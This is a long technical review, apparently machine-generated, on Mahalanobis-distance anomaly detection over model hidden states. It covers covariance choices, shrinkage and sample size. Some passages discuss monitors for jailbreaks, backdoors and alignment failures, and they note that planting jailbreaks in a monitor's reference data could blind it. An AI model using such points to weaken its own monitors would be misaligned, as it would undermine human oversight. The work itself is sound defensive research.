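The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both lie 1.5 standard deviations from the mean in each coordinate. The squared distance computed with a diagonal covariance matrix has no term for the product $ab$, so it is 4.5 for both points. With the full matrix, it is about 2.4 for the first point and 45 for the second. If the vectors follow the Gaussian, about 31% of them have a larger full-matrix distance than (1.5, 1.5), and fewer than one in a billion have a larger one than (1.5, −1.5).

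The diagonal score can rank points in the wrong order because it is too high for some and too low for others. It gives (2, 2) a squared distance of 8 and (1, −1) a squared distance of 2, whereas the full matrix gives 4.2 and 20.

Coordinates of a hidden state can be strongly dependent even when every pairwise correlation is weak, so plotting two coordinates at a time may not reveal the dependence. For example, if 100 coordinates are independent with variance 1, and a 101st equals their sum divided by 10 plus a little noise, the 101st has a correlation of only about 0.1 with each of the others, yet together they determine it almost completely. A vector can break this relationship while having an ordinary value in every coordinate. It would get a high score with the full covariance matrix but not with the diagonal one.

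### Distances along principal components

The principal components of the reference vectors are directions at right angles to each other. The first is the direction of greatest variance, the second has the greatest variance of those at right angles to the first, and so on. Mathematically they are the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $\Sigma$, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then a plain sum:

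$$d^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\bigl(u_i^\top (x-\mu)\bigr)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

In the example, the components are the two diagonals of the plot, with variances 1.9 and 0.1. Each point deviates along only one diagonal, with a squared deviation of 4.5. Dividing by the variance along that diagonal gives 2.4 for one point and 45 for the other.

Over the vectors used in the fit, every term in the sum averages exactly 1, however small the variance along that component. For an OOD text, a few small-variance components can dominate the score because each squared deviation is divided by $\lambda_i$. This happens only if the text deviates along them more than the fitted text does, since a component along which all text barely varies contributes about 1 for familiar and unfamiliar text alike. The squared Euclidean distance adds up the same squared deviations without dividing, so the large-variance components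 dominate it.

Tonini, Vandin and colleagues (2024) state in *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* that, as the leading components come to explain all the variance of the normal data, the Mahalanobis distance of a new observation tends to its distance along the remaining components. Their data came from sensors on a machine that makes tissue paper, but the argument applies to covariance matrices in general. This limit describes observations that deviate along the remaining components. For ordinary data, each leading component still contributes 1 on average to the squared distance.

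### Changing the coordinates

Suppose we replace every vector $x$ by $Ax + b$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, and fit the Gaussian again. The mean becomes $A\mu + b$ and the covariance matrix becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. The new squared distance is

$$\bigl(A(x-\mu)\bigr)^\top \bigl(A\Sigma A^\top\bigr)^{-1} A(x-\mu) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

because $A$ and its inverse cancel. Rotating, stretching or mixing the coordinates has no effect on the score of any text. One choice of $A$ turns the covariance matrix into the identity, a step known as whitening, and the full-covariance score is simply the squared Euclidean distance after whitening.

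Rescaling individual coordinates leaves the diagonal score unchanged, but rotating the axes can change it. If we rotate the two-coordinate example by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are the principal components. These are uncorrelated, so the diagonal matrix now gives the same scores as the full one, 2.4 and 45. With a spherical covariance, the ranking stays the same under rotation but can change when we rescale individual coordinates.

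The axes of a hidden state are partly arbitrary. If we multiplied all hidden states by an invertible matrix, and multiplied the weights of a linear layer that takes them as input by the inverse, the layer would compute the same output, but a diagonal detector might give different results.

The full-covariance score is invariant only to linear changes of coordinates, so dividing each vector by its own length alters it. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, use a family of such rescalings to improve detection with image models. Shrinking the covariance towards the identity matrix also breaks the invariance, because a covariance equal to the identity in one coordinate system is generally not the identity in another.

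### Between full and diagonal

A covariance matrix can record some of the correlations without storing 295,296 numbers. The low-rank-plus-diagonal form is

$$\Sigma = WW^\top + \Psi$$

where $W$ has $D$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $\Psi$ is diagonal. Each column of $W$ describes a pattern in which many coordinates move together, and $\Psi$ holds the variance that the patterns leave over in each coordinate. With 768 coordinates and ten patterns, this takes 8,448 numbers. The two-coordinate example needs just one pattern, with $\sqrt{0.9}$ in both rows of $W$ and 0.1 as the leftover variance.

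A stricter version, probabilistic principal component analysis, gives every coordinate the same leftover variance. *SubspaceAD* (2026) uses it to find anomalies in images. The method keeps the leading components, which explain most of the variance of normal image patches, and scores a new patch by the squared length of whatever lies outside them:

$$s(x) = \bigl\lVert (x-\mu) - CC^\top (x-\mu) \bigr\rVert^2$$

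The columns of $C$ are the leading components. All directions outside them get equal weight, so a deviation along the smallest component counts the same as an equal deviation along another component outside $C$ with 100 times the variance. A full covariance matrix would weight the first deviation 100 times as heavily as the second.

Kamoi and Kobayashi instead keep the full-covariance weights but sum the terms for only some of the components. They call this sum the partial Mahalanobis distance. Computing it separately for the large-variance and small-variance components directly tests which ones contain the useful information.

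Removing correlated coordinates also makes the matrix easier to invert, but it is riskier. Tonini and colleagues do this with the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of a coordinate's variance that the other coordinates predict. They repeatedly drop the coordinate with the largest factor until all factors are below 5. In the two-coordinate example, $R^2$ is 0.81 and the factor is 5.3, so they would drop one coordinate, and both points would then score 2.25.

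The variance inflation factor is also the factor by which a full covariance matrix amplifies a change in a single coordinate. In the example, moving only the first coordinate from 0 to 1.5 adds 2.25 to the diagonal score and 11.8 to the full one. The procedure therefore starts with the coordinates where the full matrix is most sensitive to such a change.

### Small-variance directions in image networks

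The clearest tests of small-variance directions come from image networks. In their house-number test, Kamoi and Kobayashi used a network that sorts photographs into ten classes and has 512 coordinates in its last hidden layer. They computed partial distances with the class-conditional score and found the following:

| Components used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92% |
| 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
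| 1 to 9 | 88.09% |

Leaving out the first nine components, which explain about 70% of the variance, did not hurt detection. This was also true for the single Gaussian without class labels, which reached 93.94% with those components left out. Euclidean distance from the mean, which depends mostly on the high-variance directions, reached 89.33%.

The nine leading components are also the ones the classifier needs. A new classifier fitted to them alone was right 94.1% of the time, as good as with all 512, while one fitted to the other 503 managed 20.5%, where guessing gives 10%. The network had learned to keep its familiar images nearly flat along those 503 directions, and the house numbers spread out more along them. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the Mahalanobis distance draws on different information from scores based on the classifier's confidence. They therefore combined it with ODIN,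 a refined version of maximum softmax probability. For a second network trained on the same ten classes, ODIN alone had an AUROC of 95.5%, the single Gaussian 97.7%, and the combination 99.4%. (These scores used several layers and some OOD images for tuning.)

The small-variance components are sufficient in this experiment, but individually they may not be more informative than the leading ones. The nine leading components alone reached 88%, and they were compared with 503 small-variance components.

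Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, compared the same three kinds of covariance matrix as the BLiMP experiment. They looked for defects in photographs from 15 categories of a standard inspection dataset. They took features from a network trained on ordinary pictures and fitted Gaussians only to flawless examples. At the seventh of the network's nine levels, average AUROC was 82.9% with spherical covariance, 85.1% with diagonal covariance and 96.7% with full covariance, which they estimated using shrinkage. As on BLiMP, most of the gain came from including the correlations.

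The BLiMP comparison used the layer that suited the full matrix best, which may have exaggerated its advantage. Results from Rippel and colleagues help with this doubt. Spherical and diagonal covariance did best at the ninth level, with 83.3% and 87.8%. When each kind of matrix uses its own best level, the gap between diagonal and full only narrows from 11.6 points to 8.9. Rippel and colleagues also found that the principal components with little variance were crucial for telling defective objects from flawless ones.

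Newer image models vary more in which principal components help detection. Janiak and colleagues measured the false positive rate for a range of pre-trained models, using only the first or only the last components. In one vision transformer, the components with the smallest variance accounted for most of the detection performance. Some models came close to their best result with a few leading components, while others needed most of the components. A large average gap between familiar and unfamiliar images along many components did not guarantee good detection, because detection also depends on how widely the scores scatter around their averages.

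### Intent classification with RoBERTa

The most detailed evidence for text comes from Podolskiy and colleagues, who tested detectors for requests that a dialogue system doesn't support. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise the supported kinds of request, called intents. The table compares maximum softmax probability with the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned model's vectors. All figures are percentages.

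| Dataset | AUROC: softmax / Mahalanobis | FPR95, in-distribution positive | FPR95, OOD positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (150 intents) | 97.1 / 98.4 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 11.6 / 6.8 |
| ROSTD (12 intents) | 99.3 / 99.8 | 1.8 / 1.0 | 2.2 / 0.5 |
| ROSTD, merged into 3 intents | 99.2 / 99.8 | 1.7 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.2 |
| SNIPS (7 intents, some held out as OOD) | 95.3 / 97.6 | 18.2 / 11.2 | 25.5 / 12.3 |

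The Mahalanobis distance did best in all of these comparisons. Its gains in AUROC look small because softmax confidence was already close to the maximum, but the false positive rates fell by more than a third. The SNIPS figures are the least certain, since they vary widely with the choice of held-out intents. The results also depend on the vectors used. With an older convolutional network on SNIPS, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 87.1%, compared with 93.7% for softmax confidence.

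Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the result to how fine-tuning arranges the vectors. The mean vectors of the 150 intents in CLINC150 are almost at right angles to each other and have nearly the same length, and individual requests lie close to the mean of their intent. Familiar requests therefore occupy about 150 of the 768 dimensions and barely vary in the rest. There is no reason to expect unsupported requests to stay within those 150 dimensions.

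To check this, they drew heatmaps with one row per request and one column per principal component, each cell showing that component's term in the squared distance. With fine-tuned RoBERTa, familiar and unfamiliar requests looked clearly different. According to the text, the unfamiliar ones had large terms beyond the 150th component. (The caption appears to reverse this, but the text's version fits a detector in which high scores mean OOD.) The pattern did not appear in RoBERTa without fine-tuning or in the convolutional network. The informative small-variance directions in this experiment came largely from training on the intents, so detectors that use an ordinary language model may lack them.

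In the same study, every version of the Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance by a wide margin. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute this to correlations between dimensions, which Euclidean distance ignores. But Euclidean distance also ignores the variance of each dimension, and they did not test a diagonal covariance matrix, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, did test a diagonal matrix on the same datasets, also with fine-tuned RoBERTa, but with only five or ten examples per intent. Their results weaken the case for full covariance. In all eight comparisons, the AUROC of the diagonal matrix was within 0.6 points of that of a full matrix with shrinkage, and in one it was slightly higher. This may be partly because correlations are hard to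 estimate from so few examples. But ten examples for each of the 150 intents in CLINC150 give 1,500 vectors, enough to invert the full matrix without shrinkage, and even there the full matrix scored only 96.1%, against 95.7% for the diagonal one. Some of the advantage over Euclidean distance that Podolskiy and colleagues found may therefore come from giving each dimension its own variance.

No covariance matrix helps when an unsupported request closely resembles a supported one. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted a request to read one out. On SNIPS, performance dropped when one of two closely related search intents was familiar and the other was held out. Unsupported requests like these probably lie inside the cloud of familiar requests along every component, so there is no unusual combination of coordinates to detect. Some of the worst apparent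 errors were labelling mistakes, such as a request for today's weather forecast labelled as OOD although the system has a weather intent.

### Coordinates with very large variance

In many transformers, a few coordinates of the hidden states vary far more than the others. These coordinates dominate in a Gaussian model with spherical covariance. Models with diagonal or full covariance divide by the variance, so they give these coordinates no more weight than the others.

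A single high-variance coordinate can almost entirely determine how texts rank by Euclidean distance from the mean. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates holds 9% of the total variance, the others share the rest equally, and all are independent and Gaussian. That coordinate contributes 9% of the average squared distance, but about 98% of its variance across ordinary vectors.

The figure of 9% is realistic. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, found that the largest coordinate at the last layer held 9% of the variance on average across eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Its share ranged from 1% to 17% between models, and the top five coordinates together held 19% on average. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, studied 19 models that turn text into vectors. In nine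 of them, the largest coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, whereas an equal share among 768 coordinates would be about 0.13%. In those nine, measures that limit the influence of single coordinates matched human judgements of similarity and other labels better than cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In the other ten, they brought almost no benefit.

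*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few coordinates with high variance and means far from zero dominate cosine similarity in language models. It proposed standardising the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This usual remedy amounts to using a diagonal covariance matrix, because the squared length of a standardised vector is exactly the diagonal score.

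Separate variances improved the BLiMP result by only 0.003, even though RoBERTa is one of the nine models in Parupudi's group with a dominant coordinate. RoBERTa's largest coordinate may have been too small to matter at the layer used for BLiMP. Under the same assumptions as before, a coordinate with a share of 1% among 768 would account for only about 7% of the variation in the squared Euclidean distance. The coordinate's contribution may also have cancelled between the two nearly identical sentences of each pair. In that case, a detector for single documents would gain more from separate variances than BLiMP suggests.

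A coordinate can have large values without having large variance. One that is always near 1,000 has no effect on any of the scores, because they all subtract the mean. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a case that mixes large size with large variance. In every model examined so far, a few coordinates take values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, mostly at a single token position, and these values hardly change from one input to another.

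Such a token can distort a fit on individual tokens. In texts of 20 tokens, for example, one coordinate might be 1,000 at the first token and vary around 0 with variance 1 at the others, like the remaining 767 coordinates. Its mean would be 50 and its standard deviation about 218. For the other 19 tokens, a change of 1 in this coordinate would alter the squared Euclidean distance from the mean by about 100, whereas all other coordinates together would make it vary with a standard deviation of only 39. The diagonal matrix would instead give the coordinate too little weight, dividing its deviations by 218 so that an ordinary change of 1 would barely affect the distance.

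When several coordinates jump together at the same token in fixed proportions, a diagonal matrix makes the detector insensitive to all of them. A full matrix makes it insensitive only to the direction in which they jump, so it still detects unusual differences between them. A simpler solution is to leave that token out of both the fit and the scoring.

This works only if the large values stay at one position. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports them at every token in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 model families, and finds that the largest values grow with model size. The choice of layer matters too. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) examines a fine-tuned transformer in which the top 1% held 15% of the energy (the sum of squared values) in the starting vectors and 55% at layer 11. In the middle layers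 of all eight models that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, almost all of the variance lay along one direction, so a spherical Gaussian at such a layer would mostly measure deviation along that direction.

### When many directions hide an anomaly

Because full covariance gives every direction equal weight, an anomaly that affects only a few directions can be hard to detect amid the random variation in the others. For vectors that follow the Gaussian, the squared distance with full covariance has mean $D$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2D}$, or 768 and about 39 for BERT. Suppose an unusual text deviates by an extra three standard deviations along each of three components and is otherwise ordinary. This adds 27 to its squared distance on average, less than the standard deviation of 39, and the AUROC is only about 0.68. A score that used just those three components would have an AUROC above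 0.99.

Ullah, Mengersen and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities*, demonstrated this in a simulation with 30 correlated variables. They shifted 100 observations along three principal components, mixed them with 4,900 normal ones, and looked for components along which the whole batch varied more than the normal data. Adding up only those components' terms in the Mahalanobis distance detected the anomalies better than the full distance did, even though they calculated the full distance using the true mean and covariance matrix. This worked whether they shifted the observations along the leading components, the last ones or randomly chosen ones.

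Ullah and colleagues' method needs a batch with enough anomalies to raise the variance noticeably, so it can't be used on a single text. When they mixed 100 recorded network attacks of various kinds with 9,900 normal connections, selecting components improved detection only slightly, because the attacks typically affected 22 of the 26 components and left few irrelevant ones to exclude.

Nor does a diagonal matrix avoid the problem, since it also adds up $D$ terms. Its total even varies more across ordinary text, because it counts the same deviation again in every correlated coordinate. For Gaussian vectors with correlations $\rho_{jk}$, the variance of the diagonal score is

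$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(d^2_{\text{diag}}\bigr) = 2\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\rho_{jk}^2$$

If every pair among 768 coordinates had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the diagonal score would be about 115, three times that of the full-covariance score. An anomaly confined to a few directions would then be even harder to detect.

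## How much data a full covariance matrix needs

The comparisons so far mostly assume a known covariance matrix. In practice one has to estimate it from reference text, and with too little text the estimation errors can outweigh the benefit of including the correlations.

### Parameters and vectors

The three kinds of covariance matrix differ greatly in how many separate numbers they require:

| Covariance matrix | 768 coordinates | 4,096 coordinates |
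|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal | 768 | 4,096 |
| Full | 295,296 | 8,390,656 |

Each reference vector supplies $D$ numbers, while a full covariance matrix has about $D^2/2$ separate entries. With 1,500 vectors of 768 coordinates, the data contain about four numbers per entry. A model with 4,096 coordinates needs about 8,000 vectors for the same ratio.

Whether a sample is large enough therefore depends on the number of vectors per coordinate, and a sample that sounds large can be far too small. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, warn that estimating the covariance matrix of 100 variables from 200 observations is about as bad as estimating the variance of one variable from two observations.

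### When the matrix has no inverse

Let $\Sigma$ be the true covariance matrix and $\hat\Sigma$ the estimate from $n$ vectors. The estimate depends only on the vectors' deviations from their mean. These deviations sum to zero, so they span at most $n-1$ dimensions, and the estimated variance is zero in every direction perpendicular to all of them. The rank of $\hat\Sigma$ is therefore at most $n-1$, but it must be $D$ for $\hat\Sigma$ to have an inverse.

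A common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the positive eigenvalues and leaves the zeros at zero. Deviations along the missing directions then have no effect on the score. Suppose the reference text consists of just two vectors, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The estimate and its pseudoinverse are

$$\hat\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat\Sigma^{+} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

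The point (1.5, 1.5) gets a squared distance of 2.25, but (1.5, −1.5) gets 0, the same as the mean. With the true matrix from the earlier two-coordinate example, (1.5, −1.5) was the extreme outlier, with a squared distance of 45.

You can't detect the problem from the reference vectors' scores. If the $n$ vectors span all $n-1$ directions, the pseudoinverse gives each a squared distance of exactly $n-1$, however typical or odd the vector is.

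More text does not always make the matrix invertible. LayerNorm, a step in many transformers, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, divides by their spread, then multiplies coordinate $i$ by a learned scale $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned offset $\beta_i$. Every output vector $h$ therefore satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{h_i-\beta_i}{\gamma_i} = 0$$

so its variance along one fixed direction is exactly zero. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, confirmed this on nine models with LayerNorm before training. Five models with RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction, had no such direction. They also found that training creates further directions with almost no variance.

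Each layer of BERT and RoBERTa ends with a LayerNorm, so the constraint applies to their hidden states, and it still holds after mean pooling. Rounding errors usually leave a tiny positive variance along that direction, so software may invert the matrix without reporting an error. Along that direction, the detector then divides a new text's rounding error by the typical rounding error in the data used to fit the covariance. If the model later runs at a different numerical precision, every text's score could rise.

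### New text scores higher than the reference text

Even with enough vectors for an inverse, the distances of new text are inflated by an amount that depends on $n$ and $D$. If the vectors are independent draws from a Gaussian, the average of $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ over repeated samples is $n/(n-D-2)$ times $\Sigma^{-1}$, a standard result. Errors in the estimated mean add a further factor of $1+1/n$. The average squared distance of a new in-distribution vector is therefore

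$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[d^2(x)\bigr] = D\cdot\frac{n+1}{n-D-2} \qquad (n > D+2)$$

compared with $D$ for the vectors used in the fit. The table gives the inflation factor, the fraction in this formula.

| Reference vectors | 768 coordinates | 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.06 | no inverse |
| 5,000 | 1.18 | 5.54 |
| 15,100 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| 100,000 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

About 11 vectors per coordinate keep the inflation below 10%. Pooling each of the 1,000 reference sentences in the BLiMP fit into a single vector would have raised the inflation factor from 1.05 to 4.35.

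Estimation errors also add noise to the distances, which can change the ranking of texts, whereas doubling every distance would not. When $D$ and $n$ are both large, the extra distance of an anomalous text grows by a factor of about $1/(1-D/n)$, as the average distance does, while the standard deviation of ordinary scores grows by that factor to the power 1.5. For example, an anomaly might add 78, or two standard deviations, to the squared distance under the true 768-coordinate covariance matrix. With a matrix estimated from 1,500 reference vectors, it would add about 160, but the standard deviation would rise from 39 to 115, and the AUROC would fall from about 0.91 to 0.83. With 15,100 vectors, the AUROC would be about 0.90.

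These figures are optimistic for token vectors, because tokens from one text are not independent. They share a topic and a context, so 15 tokens from one sentence carry less information about the covariance matrix than 15 tokens from different sentences. The effective number of vectors usually lies between the number of texts and the number of tokens.

One can check this on held-out text from the same source. If the text's average squared distance is $1.5D$, with $D = 768$ coordinates, the fit is about as good as one from 2,300 independent Gaussian vectors. The held-out text should consist of whole documents, since tokens from a document used in the fit would make the average distance too small.

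Setting the threshold on held-out text matters most when the reference set is small. With 1,500 reference vectors of 768 coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance of new vectors averages about 1,580, so a threshold that passes 95% of the reference vectors would flag almost every new text.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* uses only 200 clean examples, with vectors of up to several thousand coordinates. It fits a diagonal covariance matrix within each layer and reserves a full matrix, with shrinkage, for the 28 to 48 layer scores. To set the threshold, it leaves out one example at a time, refits the matrix across layers on the other 199 and scores the example left out. The target false positive rate was 10%, but in the backdoor tests the four models' average rates were between 12.5% and 15.7%.

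The paper attributes the excess to chance variation in a sample of 200, but chance alone would not explain why all four averages are too high. One possible reason is that the procedure, as described, refits only the matrix across layers, while the means and variances within each layer still come from all 200 examples. For a single coordinate ($D=1$) and 200 examples, the inflation formula gives 2%. This is small, but it systematically raises the sum over thousands of coordinates.

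### Shrinkage

Estimated eigenvalues are too spread out. If all the true variances are 1 and there are 1,500 vectors with 768 coordinates, the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$ range from about 0.08 to 2.9. The detector then gives deviations along the smallest component 12 times too much weight. Shrinkage corrects this by blending the estimate with a spherical matrix of the same average variance:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma + \alpha m I, \qquad m = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{D}$$

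Here $\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the shrinkage. Shrinkage leaves the directions of the principal components unchanged and replaces each eigenvalue $\hat\lambda_i$ with $(1-\alpha)\hat\lambda_i+\alpha m$. Any $\alpha$ above zero makes the matrix invertible, unless all the vectors are identical.

In the example with two reference vectors, the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$ are 2 and 0, with an average of 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 changes them to 1.9 and 0.1. These happen to be the true values from the earlier example, so the score of (1.5, −1.5) rises from 0 to the correct 45. A different $\alpha$ would give an incorrect score, but it would still be far above 0.

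Ledoit and Wolf choose $\alpha$ to minimise the expected squared error of the blended matrix. The best value is the squared error of the estimate divided by the spread of its eigenvalues. Both can be computed from the data. With $\tilde x_k$ for the $k$-th vector minus the mean, and $\lVert A\rVert^2$ for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix divided by $D$, the formula is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\min(\hat\beta^2,\hat\delta^2)}{\hat\delta^2}, \qquad \hat\beta^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl\lVert \tilde x_k\tilde x_k^\top-\hat\Sigma\bigr\rVert^2, \qquad \hat\delta^2 = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(\hat\lambda_i-m)^2$$

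The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of the $n$ matrices $\tilde x_k\tilde x_k^\top$, so $\hat\beta^2$ estimates its error from how much they disagree.

For a larger example, suppose that half of 768 true eigenvalues are 1.9 and half are 0.1. Their average squared deviation from 1 is 0.81. For 1,500 independent Gaussian vectors, the expected error of the estimate is about 0.51. Ledoit and Wolf show that this error adds to the true average squared deviation, so the estimated eigenvalues have an average squared deviation of 1.32, and $\alpha$ is 0.51/1.32, or 0.39. $\alpha$ drops to 0.06 with 15,100 vectors and rises to 0.94 with 60.

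The method minimises error in the covariance matrix, which doesn't necessarily give the best anomaly detection. It treats an error of 0.1 in a variance the same whether the true variance is 0.1 or 10, but the error affects the Mahalanobis distance much more when the true variance is 0.1. In the example with 1,500 vectors, shrinkage raises the estimated variance of a component from 0.05 to 0.42 when the true variance is 0.1, so deviations along that component get only a quarter of the weight they should. If unfamiliar text stands out in small-variance directions, strong shrinkage removes some of the signal along with the noise.

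Conversely, a few coordinates with very large variance increase the spread $\hat\delta^2$ and so reduce $\alpha$, leaving the other coordinates with less shrinkage than they would get on their own. *CLASP* (2026), a detector for unusual images, avoids this problem by standardising every coordinate before applying the Ledoit-Wolf formula. It also adds a small constant to the diagonal for numerical stability. Shrinking the covariance matrix of the standardised vectors towards the identity matrix is equivalent to shrinking the original covariance matrix towards its diagonal. The result is the full matrix at $\alpha=0$ and the diagonal matrix at $\alpha=1$, so this version is a natural choice for someone undecided between them.

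Shrinkage matters less when there is plenty of data. *MM++* (2026) reduced the reference set of an image detector from 1.28 million to 115,000 images, with negligible effect on its results. The image model has 768 coordinates, so the inflation formula gives less than 1% for 115,000 vectors. The paper therefore kept the plain estimate for detectors that use one layer. Its own method, which combines features from several layers, needs Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage.

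### Removing directions on purpose

Fitting the Gaussian in fewer dimensions also reduces the amount of data needed. *TrajGuard* (2026), which looks for jailbreaks in a language model's hidden states, projects those states onto their leading principal components and then applies shrinkage to the covariance matrix in that smaller space.

In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) argue that removing small-variance directions also improves detection. They keep the leading components that explain 99% of the variance and invert only those. If the eigenvalue at the 95% point is still at least 1% of the largest, they keep only enough components to explain 95%. They compared this method with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and Euclidean distance on three image models, four datasets, and near and far OOD images. Their method beat both distances in 22 of the 24 cases.

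This seems to contradict the experiments in which the small-variance directions carried the signal. A shortage of data doesn't obviously explain the difference, since one of the datasets, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images. The difference may come from the networks. Kamoi and Kobayashi used networks trained on the familiar classes, whereas Bolluyt and Comaniciu used general-purpose models without further training. Bolluyt and Comaniciu think such models have many features the new task does not use, and that dividing by their tiny variances amplifies noise. But Rippel and colleagues also used a general-purpose network and found the small-variance components crucial for spotting defects, so this can't be the whole explanation.

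### Five or ten examples per intent

Talur and colleagues isolated the effect of sample size for text data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 60 requests from the ROSTD dataset, five for each of its 12 intents. They then computed the covariance matrix from those 60 requests and again from the full training set of about 30,000, without changing the fine-tuned model.

Estimating the covariance matrix from 60 vectors gave an AUROC of 84.98%, and estimating it from 30,000 gave 98.92%. At a 95% true positive rate, the false positive rate fell from 38% to 4% with OOD as the positive class, and from 75% to 5% with in-distribution as the positive class. Podolskiy and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.8% when the model is also fine-tuned on all 30,000 requests. So most of the loss came from estimating the covariance matrix from too few vectors, and hardly any came from fine-tuning the model on only 60 examples.

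A covariance matrix estimated from 60 vectors has rank at most 59, so the pseudoinverse leaves at least 709 of the 768 directions out of the score. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 400 vectors and only modestly after that. The matrix still has no inverse at 400 vectors, which suggests that at most a few hundred directions are especially useful for detection.

They then compared four estimates using only the few examples available, repeating each test 20 times with new samples. The unregularised matrix uses the pseudoinverse where necessary, and the shrinkage column uses a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1. All figures are AUROC in percent.

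| Dataset | Examples per intent | Vectors | Full, unregularised | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Ledoit-Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, merged into 3 intents | 5 | 15 | 71.39 | 94.79 | 94.94 | 94.93 |
| SNIPS (5 intents) | 5 | 25 | 76.63 | 90.46 | 90.23 | 90.23 |
| ROSTD | 5 | 60 | 85.13 | 93.87 | 94.39 | 94.33 |
| CLINC150 | 5 | 750 | 94.34 | 94.42 | 94.84 | 94.76 |
| ROSTD, merged into 3 intents | 10 | 30 | 87.23 | 95.99 | 96.48 | 96.45 |
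| SNIPS (5 intents) | 10 | 50 | 85.27 | 90.57 | 90.68 | 90.67 |
| ROSTD | 10 | 120 | 94.44 | 96.79 | 97.37 | 97.27 |
| CLINC150 | 10 | 1,500 | 96.07 | 95.73 | 96.05 | 96.00 |

With 15 to 60 vectors, the unregularised matrix does much worse than the diagonal one. With 750 it does almost as well, and with 1,500, enough for it to have an inverse, it is 0.34 points ahead. That lead is small but probably real, since results varied by only about 0.26 points between runs. With 1,500 vectors, the unregularised matrix also matches the shrunken ones, even though, according to the Gaussian formula, its distances for new text are about twice as large as they should be.

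Shrinkage always came close to the best result. The fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1 did as well as the Ledoit-Wolf formula, so the exact amount of shrinkage hardly mattered on these datasets. On three of the four datasets, the best of these corrected distances beat every score based on the classifier's outputs or gradients. On CLINC150 with five examples per intent, two of those scores did better by about 0.1 points.

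Talur and colleagues posted the paper in September 2026, but its copyright line is dated 2023, and it tests only the base version of RoBERTa. The vectors come from a model fine-tuned on the intents, and ordinary hidden states may need more reference text.

The covariance formula used in the experiment with 30,000 vectors takes deviations from the overall mean, so it needs no intent labels. Someone with five labelled examples per intent and thousands of unlabelled requests could estimate the covariance matrix from the unlabelled requests, though some of those may themselves be unusual.

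### Unusual text in the reference data

A few unusual texts in the reference data can make many similar ones hard to detect later. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ reference vectors share the same deviation from the rest. They add variance in that direction in proportion to the square of the deviation. The same deviation in a new vector therefore adds at most about $n/k$ to its squared distance, however large the deviation is. With 20 such vectors among 10,000, the limit is about 500.

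Adding a few examples to the reference data can reduce false alarms. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, a monitor that combined a safety classifier with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data, it flagged 7.6%, and its average detection rate for unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. But if 20 jailbreaks were accidentally included in the reference data, the monitor might also miss other jailbreaks.

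Shrinkage and Ledoit-Wolf only protect against small samples, although Talur and colleagues call them robust estimators. Estimators that resist contamination limit the influence of outlying vectors. The best-known one, the minimum covariance determinant, looks for the most compact subset of a given size, such as 75% of the vectors, and computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone. The subset must have more vectors than there are coordinates, so reducing the dimension first helps. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes a detector of this type, which applies kernel principal component analysis, a nonlinear way of reducing the dimension, to averaged hidden states and then computes a robust covariance matrix. Contamination-resistant estimators can't distinguish contamination from rare but legitimate text, so they might also discard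 the 20 Swahili conversations.

### Memory and computing time

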